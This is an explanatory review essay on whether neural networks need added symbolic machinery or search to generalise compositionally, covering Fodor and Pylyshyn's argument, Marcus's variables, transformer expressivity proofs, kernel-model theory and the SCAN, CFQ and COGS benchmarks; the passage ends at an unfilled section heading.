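# Whether neural networks need added search or symbolic machinery to generalise compositionally

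## The question and the argument it comes from

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts learned separately. A child who can jump backwards and walk twice on request can skip backwards twice once she learns the verb "skip", without being shown that combination. The meaning of the phrase follows from its words and how they fit together, so learning one verb lets her understand many new phrases. Artificial neural networks, the systems of weighted connections behind chatbots and image generators, learn from examples. For nearly four decades researchers have argued over whether examples are enough to give a network this ability or whether designers must add something else.

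The proposed additions are symbolic machinery and search. Symbolic machinery is a program that applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, such as a parser, a planner, a proof checker or a code interpreter. Search means generating several candidate steps or solutions, evaluating them, and continuing from the better ones. Either is added if the designers supply it, and learned if training forms an equivalent in the network's weights. A hybrid system, which much of the literature calls neuro-symbolic, combines a trained network with added search or symbolic machinery.

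Systematicity and productivity are related to compositional generalisation but distinct from it. A system is systematic if being able to process some combinations brings with it the ability to process structurally related ones, so that if it can follow "skip, then jump" it can also follow "jump, then skip". A system is productive if it can handle combinations longer or more deeply nested than any it met in training, such as a command with twenty clauses when the longest training command had five. A system might have one property without the other. For example, it could swap verbs freely in short commands but fail at twenty clauses, or repeat one action any number of times but fail when the verb changes.

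Systematicity also comes in degrees. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, revive a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic system handles new sentences only if each word appears in a grammatical position it already occupied in training. A quasi-systematic system can also do this with embedded clauses. A strongly systematic system handles words in positions they never occupied in training, which is roughly what the child does if she has only ever heard "skip!" as a one-word command.

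### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The dispute took its present form in Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They criticised connectionism, the movement that modelled the mind as a network of simple units, each of which sums its inputs over weighted connections and passes on a signal. They defended the "Classical" view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbolic expressions, much as in a conventional computer.

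The argument begins with the observation that anyone who knows how to say in English that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. By contrast, a traveller with a phrase book can memorise a whole sentence about Granny's cat and Uncle Arthur's mat without being able to say that it is raining. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought is systematic in the same way as language, and that animal thought mostly is too. They supposed that an animal that can learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also learn the reverse, but they admitted that their claim about animals was a bet.

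Fodor and Pylyshyn next explained why anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Their explanation was that the two sentences consist of the same parts, joined by the same rule, and that each part contributes about the same meaning to both. If each sentence were a single unanalysable item, understanding one would help with the other no more than understanding "rabbit" helps with "tree". They concluded that the mental representations behind the two thoughts must also share parts. This is an inference to the best explanation, and they remarked that no other explanation seemed to be available. It is the step in the argument most open to challenge from later developments.

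Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionist networks have no such parts. A node labelled "P and Q and R" does not contain a node for P. The label is there for the human reader, and the only relation between nodes is that one excites or inhibits another. A designer can build a network that infers P from both "P and Q and R" and "P and Q", but can just as easily build one that infers P only from "P and Q and R". They concluded that, since minds do not have gaps of that kind, the mind is not a connectionist network at the level psychology describes.

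Fodor and Pylyshyn did not say that a systematic network is impossible. A modeller could choose to include a node for "a loves b" only alongside a node for "b loves a". They answered that such a policy explains nothing until someone names a mechanism that enforces it. Training is an obvious candidate, and most of the later experiments in effect test it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025), which holds that the 1988 challenge still stands, likewise argues that one systematic network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a learning method that reliably produced such networks would.

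The second half of the argument concerns networks that do turn out to be systematic. Such a network may merely implement a symbol system, since both sides agreed that one can build a Classical machine out of network units. In that case, its units are only the hardware, and the psychological theory remains Classical. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents the whole argument as a dilemma, in which networks either fail to match human behaviour or match it only by implementing symbol systems.

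Russin and colleagues also relay two objections that seem to deserve more attention than they usually get. David Chalmers pointed out in 1993 that the features supposed to rule out systematicity belong to every network, including those that implement Classical machines. Those networks are agreed to be systematic, so the features cannot rule it out. Hadley observed in 1997 that a programmer can write a symbolic program with gaps in it, so Classical architecture does not guarantee systematicity either. These objections leave standing a weaker but still serious claim that a network that learns from examples has no built-in reason to be systematic.

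The implementation half of the argument is much less of a problem for people building AI systems. If a network formed a symbol system in its own weights during training, that would count against a theory of mind meant to do without symbols, but an engineer would welcome it because there would be nothing left to add.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also had an older argument, from productivity, which they set aside because their opponents rejected its premise. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had noted that people are very bad at understanding sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and doubted that unbounded nesting is essential to human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this difficulty to limited memory, since people do better with more time or with pencil and paper. They added that a computer can be given more memory without changing its program, whereas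 adding units to a network changes the network itself.

### Two replies

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) recount that critics have mostly argued either that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed or that networks can be more systematic.

*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026), an essay by a cognitive scientist, argues that people are often unsystematic too. Adults who have just learned something new may give the systematic answer only 70 to 90% of the time. In the essayist's own experiment on elementary group theory, participants scored near chance on questions that asked for formal rules, and professional mathematicians publish mistaken proofs. Griffiths and colleagues add that world knowledge distorts people's judgements of whether an argument is logically valid, as it does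 in language models. These findings count against the view that the mind is a flawless symbol processor. They count less clearly against the original premise, because failing at group theory is different from understanding "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Human error also gives an engineer who wants reliability little reason to accept similar errors from a machine.

An early defence of networks, Chater and Oaksford's *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), objected that connectionists were already trying to build structured representations. The best known of these became Paul Smolensky's tensor products, which bind a word to its role by multiplying vectors. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claimed to have met the 1988 challenge by training a network on a long stream of small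 compositional tasks, but Woydt and colleagues dispute this. Griffiths and colleagues report that newer architectures alone do not settle the matter, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data can still generalise unsystematically, but they find the gap between networks and people smaller than it has ever been. They report that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that no training sentence shared. GPT-2 therefore cannot have copied those sentences whole, though this does not show that a network that masters one structure also masters related ones.

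The two sides measure different things, which is part of the trouble. Vegner and colleagues point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about representations, while most tests measure behaviour, and a network can get answers right by a shortcut. Russin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates give a hundred sentences. On those sentences, nobody could distinguish a speaker who knows the twenty words and a rule for joining them from one who has memorised a hundred separate meanings. Evans suggested introducing a new name in a single sentence and seeing whether the speaker can use it with the other nine predicates. This is the same idea as the "skip" test, and versions of it recur throughout the experimental literature.

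### Marcus's case for variables

The 1988 argument concerned networks in general. In *The algebraic mind*, Marcus (2001) asked more narrowly which networks, trained on limited examples, learn to treat a pattern as a rule, a question whose answer can be calculated. By a rule he means a relation between variables, which are placeholders that any instance can fill, like x in y = x + 2.

Marcus's simplest example uses binary digits. A learner sees 1010 paired with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110, and 0000 with 0000. Asked what goes with 1111, people answer 1111. In the simulations he describes in the chapter *Relations between Variables*, a standard network with a separate unit for each digit generally produced 1110.

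The reason lies in back-propagation, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights. The change in the weight from unit i to unit j has the form Δw = η · xᵢ · δⱼ, where xᵢ is the activity of the sending unit, δⱼ is the error signal at the receiving unit, and η is a step size. The last digit is 0 in every training example, so xᵢ is 0 and the weights leading out of that input unit never change. The weights into each output unit are adjusted according to that unit's own error, and the last output unit's target was always 0. What the network learns about copying the other three digits therefore doesn't transfer to the last one. Marcus calls this training independence, and he stresses that the network makes no mathematical mistake, because the probability of a final 1 in its data was zero.

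In a further simulation, Marcus first trained a network to invert all sixteen four-digit binary inputs, so that every unit received plenty of training, and then trained it to copy only the inputs ending in 0. The network still could not copy 1111, so dead connections do not fully explain the failure.

A network can avoid this problem if one unit represents the whole number as its level of activity and a single connection of weight 1 links that unit to the output. The network then copies every number, including those absent from its training, but it cannot learn arbitrary pairings, such as names with telephone numbers. Marcus concluded that, to generalise freely, a system must distinguish variables from their instances, represent relations between variables, bind an instance to a variable, apply an operation to any instance, and extract relations between variables from examples.

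Marcus based his argument that people have such a system partly on a study of infants. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to syllables in one pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and then heard new syllables. They attended longer when the new syllables broke the pattern, as in "wo fe fe", than when they followed it, as in "wo fe wo". Marcus grants that people do not always generalise so freely. When experimenters secretly altered the feedback on pointing movements at one or two locations, people's corrections were smaller farther from those locations.

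In the book's opening chapter, *Cognitive Architecture*, Marcus limits his critique to multilayer perceptrons, the layered networks that dominated the field at the time, and says he cannot rule out designs nobody has yet proposed. He also insists that a model can be both connectionist and symbolic.

### Transformers, distributions, chains of thought and rewards

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is one such later design, and almost all large language models now use it. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. At every position, it uses matrices learned in training to compute three further vectors: a query representing the information to look for, a key representing the information available there, and a value containing the content to pass on. The output at each position is an average of the values, weighted by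 how well its query matches each key. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Because the same matrices operate at every position, copying learned at one position can carry over to another, which Marcus's digit network could not do. However, a token that never occurs in training still has no useful vector.

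Whether a network has generalised depends on what it was trained on. The training distribution describes which examples the source of the training data produces, and how often. An ordinary test uses a random share of the examples held back from training, so it has the same distribution, and nearly every test item closely resembles some training examples. A compositional test deliberately excludes certain examples from training, such as every command containing "skip" except the bare word. The excluded examples are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ from the training examples in a way that the training process did not sample. Marcus's digit problem is a test of this kind, in which the network trains on even binary numbers and is tested on an odd one. For a language model trained on trillions of tokens, finding out what the training text left out is itself a research task.

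A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. The model produces one token at a time, and each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so answering without these steps allows only a fixed amount of computation. By writing steps and reading them back, the model can do more computation on a harder problem and keep intermediate results in the text. This text plays much the same role as pencil and paper in Fodor and Pylyshyn's discussion of memory, except that the model's weights do not change. Computation done while a trained system is answering is called test-time compute.

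Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores, called rewards, for its own attempts instead of on example answers. An algorithm adjusts the system's weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. To train a language model on mathematics, developers can have it write many chains of thought for one problem and reward those that end in the right answer. The reward comes from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct. Language models trained this way to write long chains of thought are called reasoning models. The verifier may be a fully symbolic program, such as a proof checker, and still not be used after training.

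### What "needs symbols" can mean

Symbolic machinery or search can thus sit in several places, and the sentence "networks need symbols" makes a different claim about each.

| Where it sits | What the designers do in the "skip" case | What "networks need symbols" then means |
|---|---|---|
| In the network's architecture | Build in a slot for the verb and an operation that treats every filler alike | Training a general-purpose network will not reliably produce variables |
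| Around the network when it runs | Have the network turn the phrase into a short program for an interpreter, or propose several readings for a verifier to choose from | The weights alone are not dependable at the moment of answering |
| In training only | Write a program that generates commands with their correct actions, or scores the network's attempts, and then remove it | A network can learn to compose, but only with a symbolic teacher |
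| Nowhere | Train a general-purpose network on ordinary data and add nothing | The sentence is false, because the network learns the equivalent itself |

Marcus's 2001 position is about architecture. Fodor and Pylyshyn's is too, but as a theory of the mind, not as advice to engineers. Woydt and colleagues also lean towards an architectural view, and call for models that learn symbolic representations people can inspect.

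People who propose combining networks for perception with symbolic systems for inference usually have in mind machinery around the running network. Marcus's recent claims about software agents also concern this arrangement. One system of this kind is Google DeepMind's entry for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, in which a language model guided a tree search through proofs in the formal language Lean.

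Lake and Baroni's network uses symbolic machinery only in training: hidden grammars generate its practice tasks, and the trained network answers without them. Griffiths and colleagues note more generally that the networks that display compositional skill learned from data that symbolic systems generated. They conclude that symbols describe the problem a mind has to solve, while networks describe how it solves it.

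The essay on mathematical intelligence comes closest to the view that nothing need be added, but its author expects capable models to write equations, run programs and check proofs, and regards these as tools outside the intelligence, like a mathematician's notebook. The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. A language model that calls a code interpreter is a hybrid system under the definition used here, but under the essay's it is a network with a good calculator. Experiments can still show how much performance falls without the interpreter.

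The dispute involves three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that networks generalise compositionally, meaning that training alone, with nothing added when the system runs, lets them reliably handle new combinations outside the training distribution. The second is that hybrids are needed, because on some important tasks no network without added search or symbolic machinery will do as well. The third and boldest is that hybrids would bring a capability jump, a gain in one step that would have taken years at the earlier rate of progress. Failures by present networks would not show that hybrids are needed, since more data or better training might remove those failures. Even if hybrids are needed, there may be no jump if developers have been adding search and tools piece by piece all along.

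## Mathematical results on what networks can represent and learn

Some proofs about neural networks address whether any setting of the weights computes a given function, and others address whether training on a limited set of examples finds such a setting. In Marcus's digit problem, a network copies four binary digits perfectly if each input unit connects only to its corresponding output unit, but training on even numbers did not produce those weights. When suitable weights exist but training misses them, different data or a different training method might still find them, but if no weights compute the function, more data cannot help and the designers must change the system.

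### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer answering without a chain of thought can solve only problems in the class TC0. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The circuit's depth, which is the length of its longest path from input to output, must stay the same however long the input is, and the number of gates must grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Because gates at the same level can work at the same time, these are roughly the problems that a machine with enough parallel processors can solve in a fixed number of rounds.

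Every problem that a transformer with a fixed number of layers solves in one pass lies in TC0. Each layer updates all positions at once, using arithmetic that a few levels of gates can carry out, so a fixed number of layers amounts to a circuit of fixed depth. The proof assumes that each number inthe network is stored in a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens, which is enough to identify any position in the input. The limit applies to all possible weights, regardless of how the network is trained.

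Proving that a problem lies outside TC0 is harder. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that nobody has ruled out that TC0 equals P, the class of all problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. Complexity theorists believe that P is much larger. The interesting exclusions depend on conjectures that TC0 is smaller than some other class. If TC0 is smaller than P, no one-pass transformer can solve systems of linear equations of every size, or decide whether sets of "if these, then that" rules are consistent. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class between TC0 and P, no one-pass transformer can imitate every finite-state machine. Such a machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in.

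Composing permutations is the standard example. A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, such as swapping the first two, and there are 120 of these. The input is a list of permutations, and the task is to find the single rearrangement equivalent to applying them all in order. A finite-state machine with 120 states can do this, and the table for combining any two permutations has only 14,400 entries, which a network could easily store. However, *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) cites a 1986 theorem by Barrington which implies that this problem is as hard as any in NC1. Unless TC0 and NC1 coincide, no fixed-depth transformer can compose lists of every length in one pass, even with the whole table in its weights. For four or fewer objects, the problem is in TC0.

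This is a failure of productivity. The network could have every part and the rule for joining any two of them, and still fail simply because the input is too long. The theorem gives no reason to expect a network that can follow "skip, then jump" but not "jump, then skip".

The limit is also asymptotic, meaning that it concerns inputs that grow without bound. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer whose depth grows as the logarithm of input length can simulate any finite-state machine and decide whether two points in a graph are connected. For example, combining neighbours in pairs reduces a list of 1,024 permutations to one in ten rounds. Each round halves the list, so the number of rounds grows as the logarithm of its length. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated that 32 layers can handle strings of up to 107 symbols and graphs of up to 128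 points, while 80 layers can handle 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. When they trained transformers on difficult finite-state problems, the depth needed closely matched the theory. A model with 80 layers is therefore unlikely to reach this limit in ordinary use, though its training may not have found the right weights.

### Composing two functions in one layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, obtained a limit that depends on no conjecture and applies at definite sizes. Suppose a prompt lists people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen"), then lists professions ("Helen is a doctor"), and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. If g takes a person to their mother and f takes a person to their profession, the answer is f(g(John)). Let n be the number of people in each list. A single transformer layer has H attention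 heads, each of which computes its own weighted average, a vector of d numbers with p bits each. Peng and colleagues proved that the layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

The right-hand side is the number of bits needed to write down an arbitrary function f. When the layer falls short of this by R = n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p bits, it answers wrongly with probability at least R/(3n log₂ n), averaged over random functions and questions.

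Their proof imagines three people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier knows only the question. Faye and Grace may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen, but Faye does not know that he will need Helen's profession, so she must send him the entire list of professions. If she sends fewer than n log₂ n bits, at least two lists will produce the same message, and Xavier will be wrong about one of them. An attention layer is in the same position as Xavier. Its output at the query token is a ratio of sums, and the tokens describing f contribute only d numbers to the numerator and one to the denominator for each head, for a total of H(d + 1)p bits.

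For a layer with 32 heads, each producing 128 numbers of 16 bits, the left-hand side is 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. n log₂ n exceeds this at a little over 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, n log₂ n is about 132,900, R is about 66,800, and the layer must be wrong at least about 17% of the time. The error rate guaranteed by the bound never exceeds one third, however long the lists are.

The theorem is less relevant to composition than it first appears. Peng and colleagues remark that the proof barely uses g and really shows that the layer cannot evaluate f, because it has to summarise the professions before it has identified whose profession is needed. A second layer could look up Helen's profession once the first had found Helen, and they concede that their bound does not hold for multiple layers. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended the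 approach to deeper models by defining a longer chain of compositions that is hard for a transformer with L layers. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extended the one-layer result to state-space models, an alternative to transformers, so the difficulty is not specific to attention.

### What a chain of thought adds

All of these limits assume that the model answers immediately. With a chain of thought, the limits depend on how many tokens the model writes relative to the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) established most of the results in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) added to them in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.

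| Steps written | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Anything a finite-state machine can, including composing permutations, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | A million, if the power is 2 | Exactly the problems in P |

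A logarithmic number of steps adds almost nothing because there are so few possible texts of that length. Ten binary tokens can form only 1,024 texts, so a circuit could check them all in parallel and pick the one the model would have written. The TC0 bound in the table is from Kolaitis and Sengupta. Merrill and Sabharwal had at first proved a looser bound for this case, and they reported finding no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

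The permutation problem becomes easy with a linear number of steps, because the model can write down the current arrangement after each permutation, so that every new step needs only one table lookup. Li and colleagues trained transformers on this task and two others that theorists believe to be serial, repeated squaring and the evaluation of logic circuits. The networks needed great depth or failed altogether without a chain of thought, but succeeded with one once their depth passed a small threshold. Li and colleagues also trained networks on modular addition, which lies inside TC0, and found that a shallow network could solve it without a chain of thought.

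The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine for a polynomial number of steps. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. In place of a tape, the transformer uses its own text as a log of everything the machine has written. To read a cell, it adds up the machine's past movements to find the machine's current position, then looks up the symbol the machine last wrote there. The transformer generates one token for each step of the machine. The proof assumes a simplified form of attention that divides its weight equally among the best matches, and a slight change to the usual way of rescaling a layer's inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta also list a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can imitate any Turing machine if their chains of thought can be arbitrarily long.

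*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that transformers keep gaining power as they write more steps. Once the number of steps is at least linear in the input length n, raising it to any power above 1 lets them solve problems they could not solve before, so n^1.01 steps are strictly better than n. The proof needs no unproven conjecture. It relies on a similar theorem about the running time of conventional programs, so the need for longer computation on harder problems is not a special weakness of networks. Peng and colleagues proved a related lower bound for a single transformer layer, which needs a number of written steps that grows at least as the square root of n to apply a function repeatedly to its own output.

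The theorems therefore limit what a model of bounded size can compute in one pass. An added planner or code interpreter would escape this limit, but so would the network's own chain of thought or a loop that repeated its middle layers. All of these can run for longer when the input is longer. The proofs show that some problems need more serial steps than one pass provides, but they don't show that those problems need symbolic machinery.

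An advocate of hybrid systems can fairly reply that the positive results show only that suitable weights exist. Unlike a Turing machine, a trained model might make a mistake at any step, and Peng and colleagues cite experiments in which failures multiplied as tasks grew deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps would often be impractical, while an ordinary program can execute the same steps with little computation. These are good reasons to consider adding an interpreter, but they concern reliability and the amount of computation needed in practice, which the complexity results do not measure.

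### What training finds

Results on learning depend heavily on the training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (2025) mentions earlier experiments in which the connectivity task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew. A proof that perceptrons can approximate compositional tasks with few neurons does not establish whether training will find those solutions.

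*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) analyses how kernel models, which are simpler than neural networks, handle new combinations. A kernel model transforms its input in a fixed way, and training adjusts only the weights that turn the result into an answer. Its answer to a new input is a weighted sum over the training examples, where each example's contribution depends on its similarity to the new input. Very wide neural networks and networks with large initial weights behave approximately like kernel models. The theory is at best a guide to other networks, whose internal representations change substantially during training.

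Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then as similar to a red square as it is to a blue circle, and less similar to a blue square. They explain in the 2024 preprint of this work that the assumption makes the test fair because the model cannot use any other resemblance, such as a hint in the input that two items belong to the same class.

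Their main theorem follows from this assumption in a few steps, at least for inputs with two components. By definition, a test pair never occurred in training. Every training example therefore shares its first component, its second or neither, but never both. The weighted sum splits into a constant, a part that depends only on the first component and a part that depends only on the second. If the constant goes into one of the other terms, the model's answer to any new pair has the form

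f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

For a pair seen in training, the model has an extra term, f₁₂(z₁, z₂), which lets it memorise any answer. With three or more components, it can also use terms for partial combinations seen in training. The model can only add up values assigned to components and combinations from training, a constraint that Lippl and Stachenfeld call conjunction-wise additivity.

One task that such a model cannot learn is transitive equivalence. Six items belong to two hidden classes, A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other, and the model must judge whether two items belong together. Suppose the training pairs show that A goes with B, B with C, D with E, and E with F, and that B does not go with E. A person can work out all the remaining pairs. Now consider four test pairs, and let a positive score mean "same class" and a negative score "different class":

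- (A, C) should be positive, and the model computes f₁(A) + f₂(C).
- (D, F) should be positive, and the model computes f₁(D) + f₂(F).
- (A, F) should be negative, and the model computes f₁(A) + f₂(F).
- (D, C) should be negative, and the model computes f₁(D) + f₂(C).

The first two scores and the last two have the same sum, f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F). To get all four pairs right, the model would need one sum to be positive and the other negative, so it gets at least one pair wrong. Adding more pairs of the same kind to the training data would not help as long as these four were left out.

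Transitive ordering looks almost the same but causes no such difficulty. If A ranks above B and B above C, the model can give them the values 3, 2 and 1 and subtract the second item's value from the first's. The sign of the result gives the correct order for every pair, including A and C. Whether a task sounds like reasoning therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a statistical learner can generalise on it.

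Under the theorem's similarity assumption, A in the first position is no more like A in the second than like any other item. A transformer that uses the same vector for A in both positions violates this assumption, so the impossibility proof does not directly apply to it. This gap recalls Marcus's argument about variables.

### When an additive solution exists but training misses it

Even on tasks that suit them, these models can go wrong in two ways. Lippl and Stachenfeld call one of them a memorisation leak. They had a model learn to add two hidden numbers between −4 and 4 from only those pairs that contained a 0. It learned the training pairs perfectly but underestimated all the others by a constant factor. Gradient descent spreads the answer over every available term, so part of it ends up in f₁₂, which is useless for a new pair. The factor is

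m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where p is how many numbers appear in training with every possible partner, and S is the share of the model's representation devoted to each single component. In their example p is 1 and S is 0.4, so m is two thirds and the model answers 4 when the true sum is 6. If p rises to 4, m rises to 0.89.

The other failure is a shortcut. In their context task, a context signal determines which of two features gives the answer, and each feature belongs to category 1 or 2. The hardest version omits from training every case in which the first feature is in category 2 and the second in category 1, leaving three combinations of categories. The correct answers for these are 1, 1 and 2 when the first feature is relevant, and 1, 2 and 2 when the second is. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training cases right by answering 1 in the first context and 2 in the second, and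 it can memorise the rest. This strategy is wrong on every omitted case. The kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on these cases, depending on the details of their representations.

Lippl and Stachenfeld then tested deep networks on image versions of both tasks. They trained convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on small photographs, with 20,000 to 40,000 training samples. An additive formula closely predicted the networks' responses, although such networks could in principle have computed something different. On addition, their answers to new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, and larger training sets reduced the error, as the theory predicts. On the context task, they did better than chance in the two easier versions and worse than chance in the hardest. These results make the theory relevant beyond kernel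 models, but Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test the networks on transitive equivalence, where the theory predicts outright failure, and they did not test large language models. They also acknowledge that other ways of learning might overcome the limits.

### Which combinations training must cover

Designers can avoid the memorisation leak by fixing how the network combines components. If a network can only add up one value for each component, it has no f₁₂ term for storing memorised answers. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) studied which combinations training must cover for a network to handle the rest. Lippl and Stachenfeld count this among several works in which constraining how a network combines its components guarantees compositional generalisation.

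In the additive case, each answer is the sum of a value for the first component and a value for the second. If the answers for (a, b), (a, d) and (c, b) are known, the answer for (c, d) must be the second plus the third minus the first. In the task with numbers from −4 to 4, the 17 pairs that contain a 0 therefore determine the other 64. Each component must appear somewhere in training, but this is not sufficient. Suppose that training paired negative numbers only with negative numbers, and non-negative numbers only with non-negative numbers. Adding 5 to the value for every negative first number and subtracting 5 from the value for every negative second number would leave all the training answers unchanged but alter the answer for every mixed pair. Training must therefore include some mixed pairs too.

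The restriction behind this guarantee also prevents the network from learning some tasks. A network that can only add one value per component cannot even fit the training data for the context task or for transitive equivalence. Lippl and Stachenfeld also note that when a modular network has to learn how to combine its modules, the modules often fail to specialise. Designers who already know how the parts of a task combine can build that knowledge into the architecture and prove that the network will generalise. They have no such proof for open-ended tasks such as understanding ordinary language, where nobody can write down the full rule of combination.

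## Experiments on small artificial languages

In a small artificial language, a short grammar generates every sentence and its meaning, so researchers can choose exactly which combinations to leave out of a network's training data.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced the best known of these languages, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It has 13 words and 6 actions, and the network must translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP. The grammar limits how words can combine, so the language has only 20,910 commands.

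The command "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" requires 25 actions. "Jump around left" means turning left and then jumping, four times over, which takes 8 actions, and "twice" doubles that to 16. "Walk opposite right" means turning right two times and then walking, which takes 3 actions, and "thrice" triples that to 9.

Lake and Baroni test networks on the command "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" under two different splits of the data. The "add jump" split tests systematicity. The network trains on "jump" alone and on all the commands for the other verbs, so it sees "run around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" but never "jump" next to another word. The length split mainly tests productivity. The network trains on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions, which include each half of the test command separately, but the full command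 exceeds that limit.

Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and then write out the actions one at a time. When the test commands were a random fifth of the language, the best configuration got 99.8% right. Another configuration got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. On the length split the best score was 20.8%, and on "add jump" it was 1.2%.

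The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave a very different best score, 90.3%. This seems to be because the action LTURN occurs in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", so the network learns how it fits into longer sequences, whereas JUMP occurs only as the answer to a single one-word command. This resembles Marcus's digit problem, where a network could not produce a 1 in a position that had always held a 0.

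Even the successful networks did not behave as if they had learned a rule. One that had seen "turn left" only as a standalone command in training could execute "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". To address the objection that a single example gives a network little evidence that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk", Lake and Baroni added longer "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 of these, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining "jump" commands right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but they needed many more examples than a person would.

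*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up study that was partly a criticism of the original tests. The study's new splits rearranged familiar words into new phrases such as "jump around right". Networks did considerably better on these than on the original tests, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose.

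### CFQ and COGS

Two later benchmarks came closer to ordinary language. In CFQ, from *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), a network must turn English questions into database queries. One example in *-CFQ* (2020) is a question about which art director of a certain film was a parent of a certain person. CFQ's designers kept individual words and rules about equally common in training and testing but made their combinations as different as possible, a difference they called compound divergence. As it rose, the accuracy of three standard networks fell, and on one split they scored between 29% and 37%. Compound divergence explained more than 80% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained 22% at most.

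*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) trains and tests networks on translating English sentences into logical formulas. The 24,155 training examples deliberately omit 21 types of sentence that appear in the test set. For instance, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as the subject of a sentence, and the network must then interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". Some test sentences put such a noun inside an embedded clause, which Hadley required a strongly systematic learner to handle. The networks scored 96 to 99% on test sentences of the types seen in training, but on the omitted types the transformer averaged 35% and two recurrent networks averaged 32% and 16%.

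Eighteen of the 21 types are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it has not appeared before. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) notes that this amounts to filling fixed templates. The other three types are structural. In one, phrases like "the cake on the table" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in testing. The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than the two levels allowed in training. Accuracy on all three was zero or close to it, and a transformer five times as large did no better overall.

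*ReCOGS* (2023) argued that three incidental details of the notation have a large effect on COGS scores. If so, a network may combine the meanings correctly and still fail because it cannot write the required formula. Kim and Linzen had already checked one such detail. COGS numbers its variables by word position, so longer sentences need numbers that may be rare or absent in training. However, only 0.5% of the errors on deeper nesting were formulas with the right structure and the wrong numbers. In 90.3% of the errors, the network ended its answer too early.

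### Adding a parser and an interpreter

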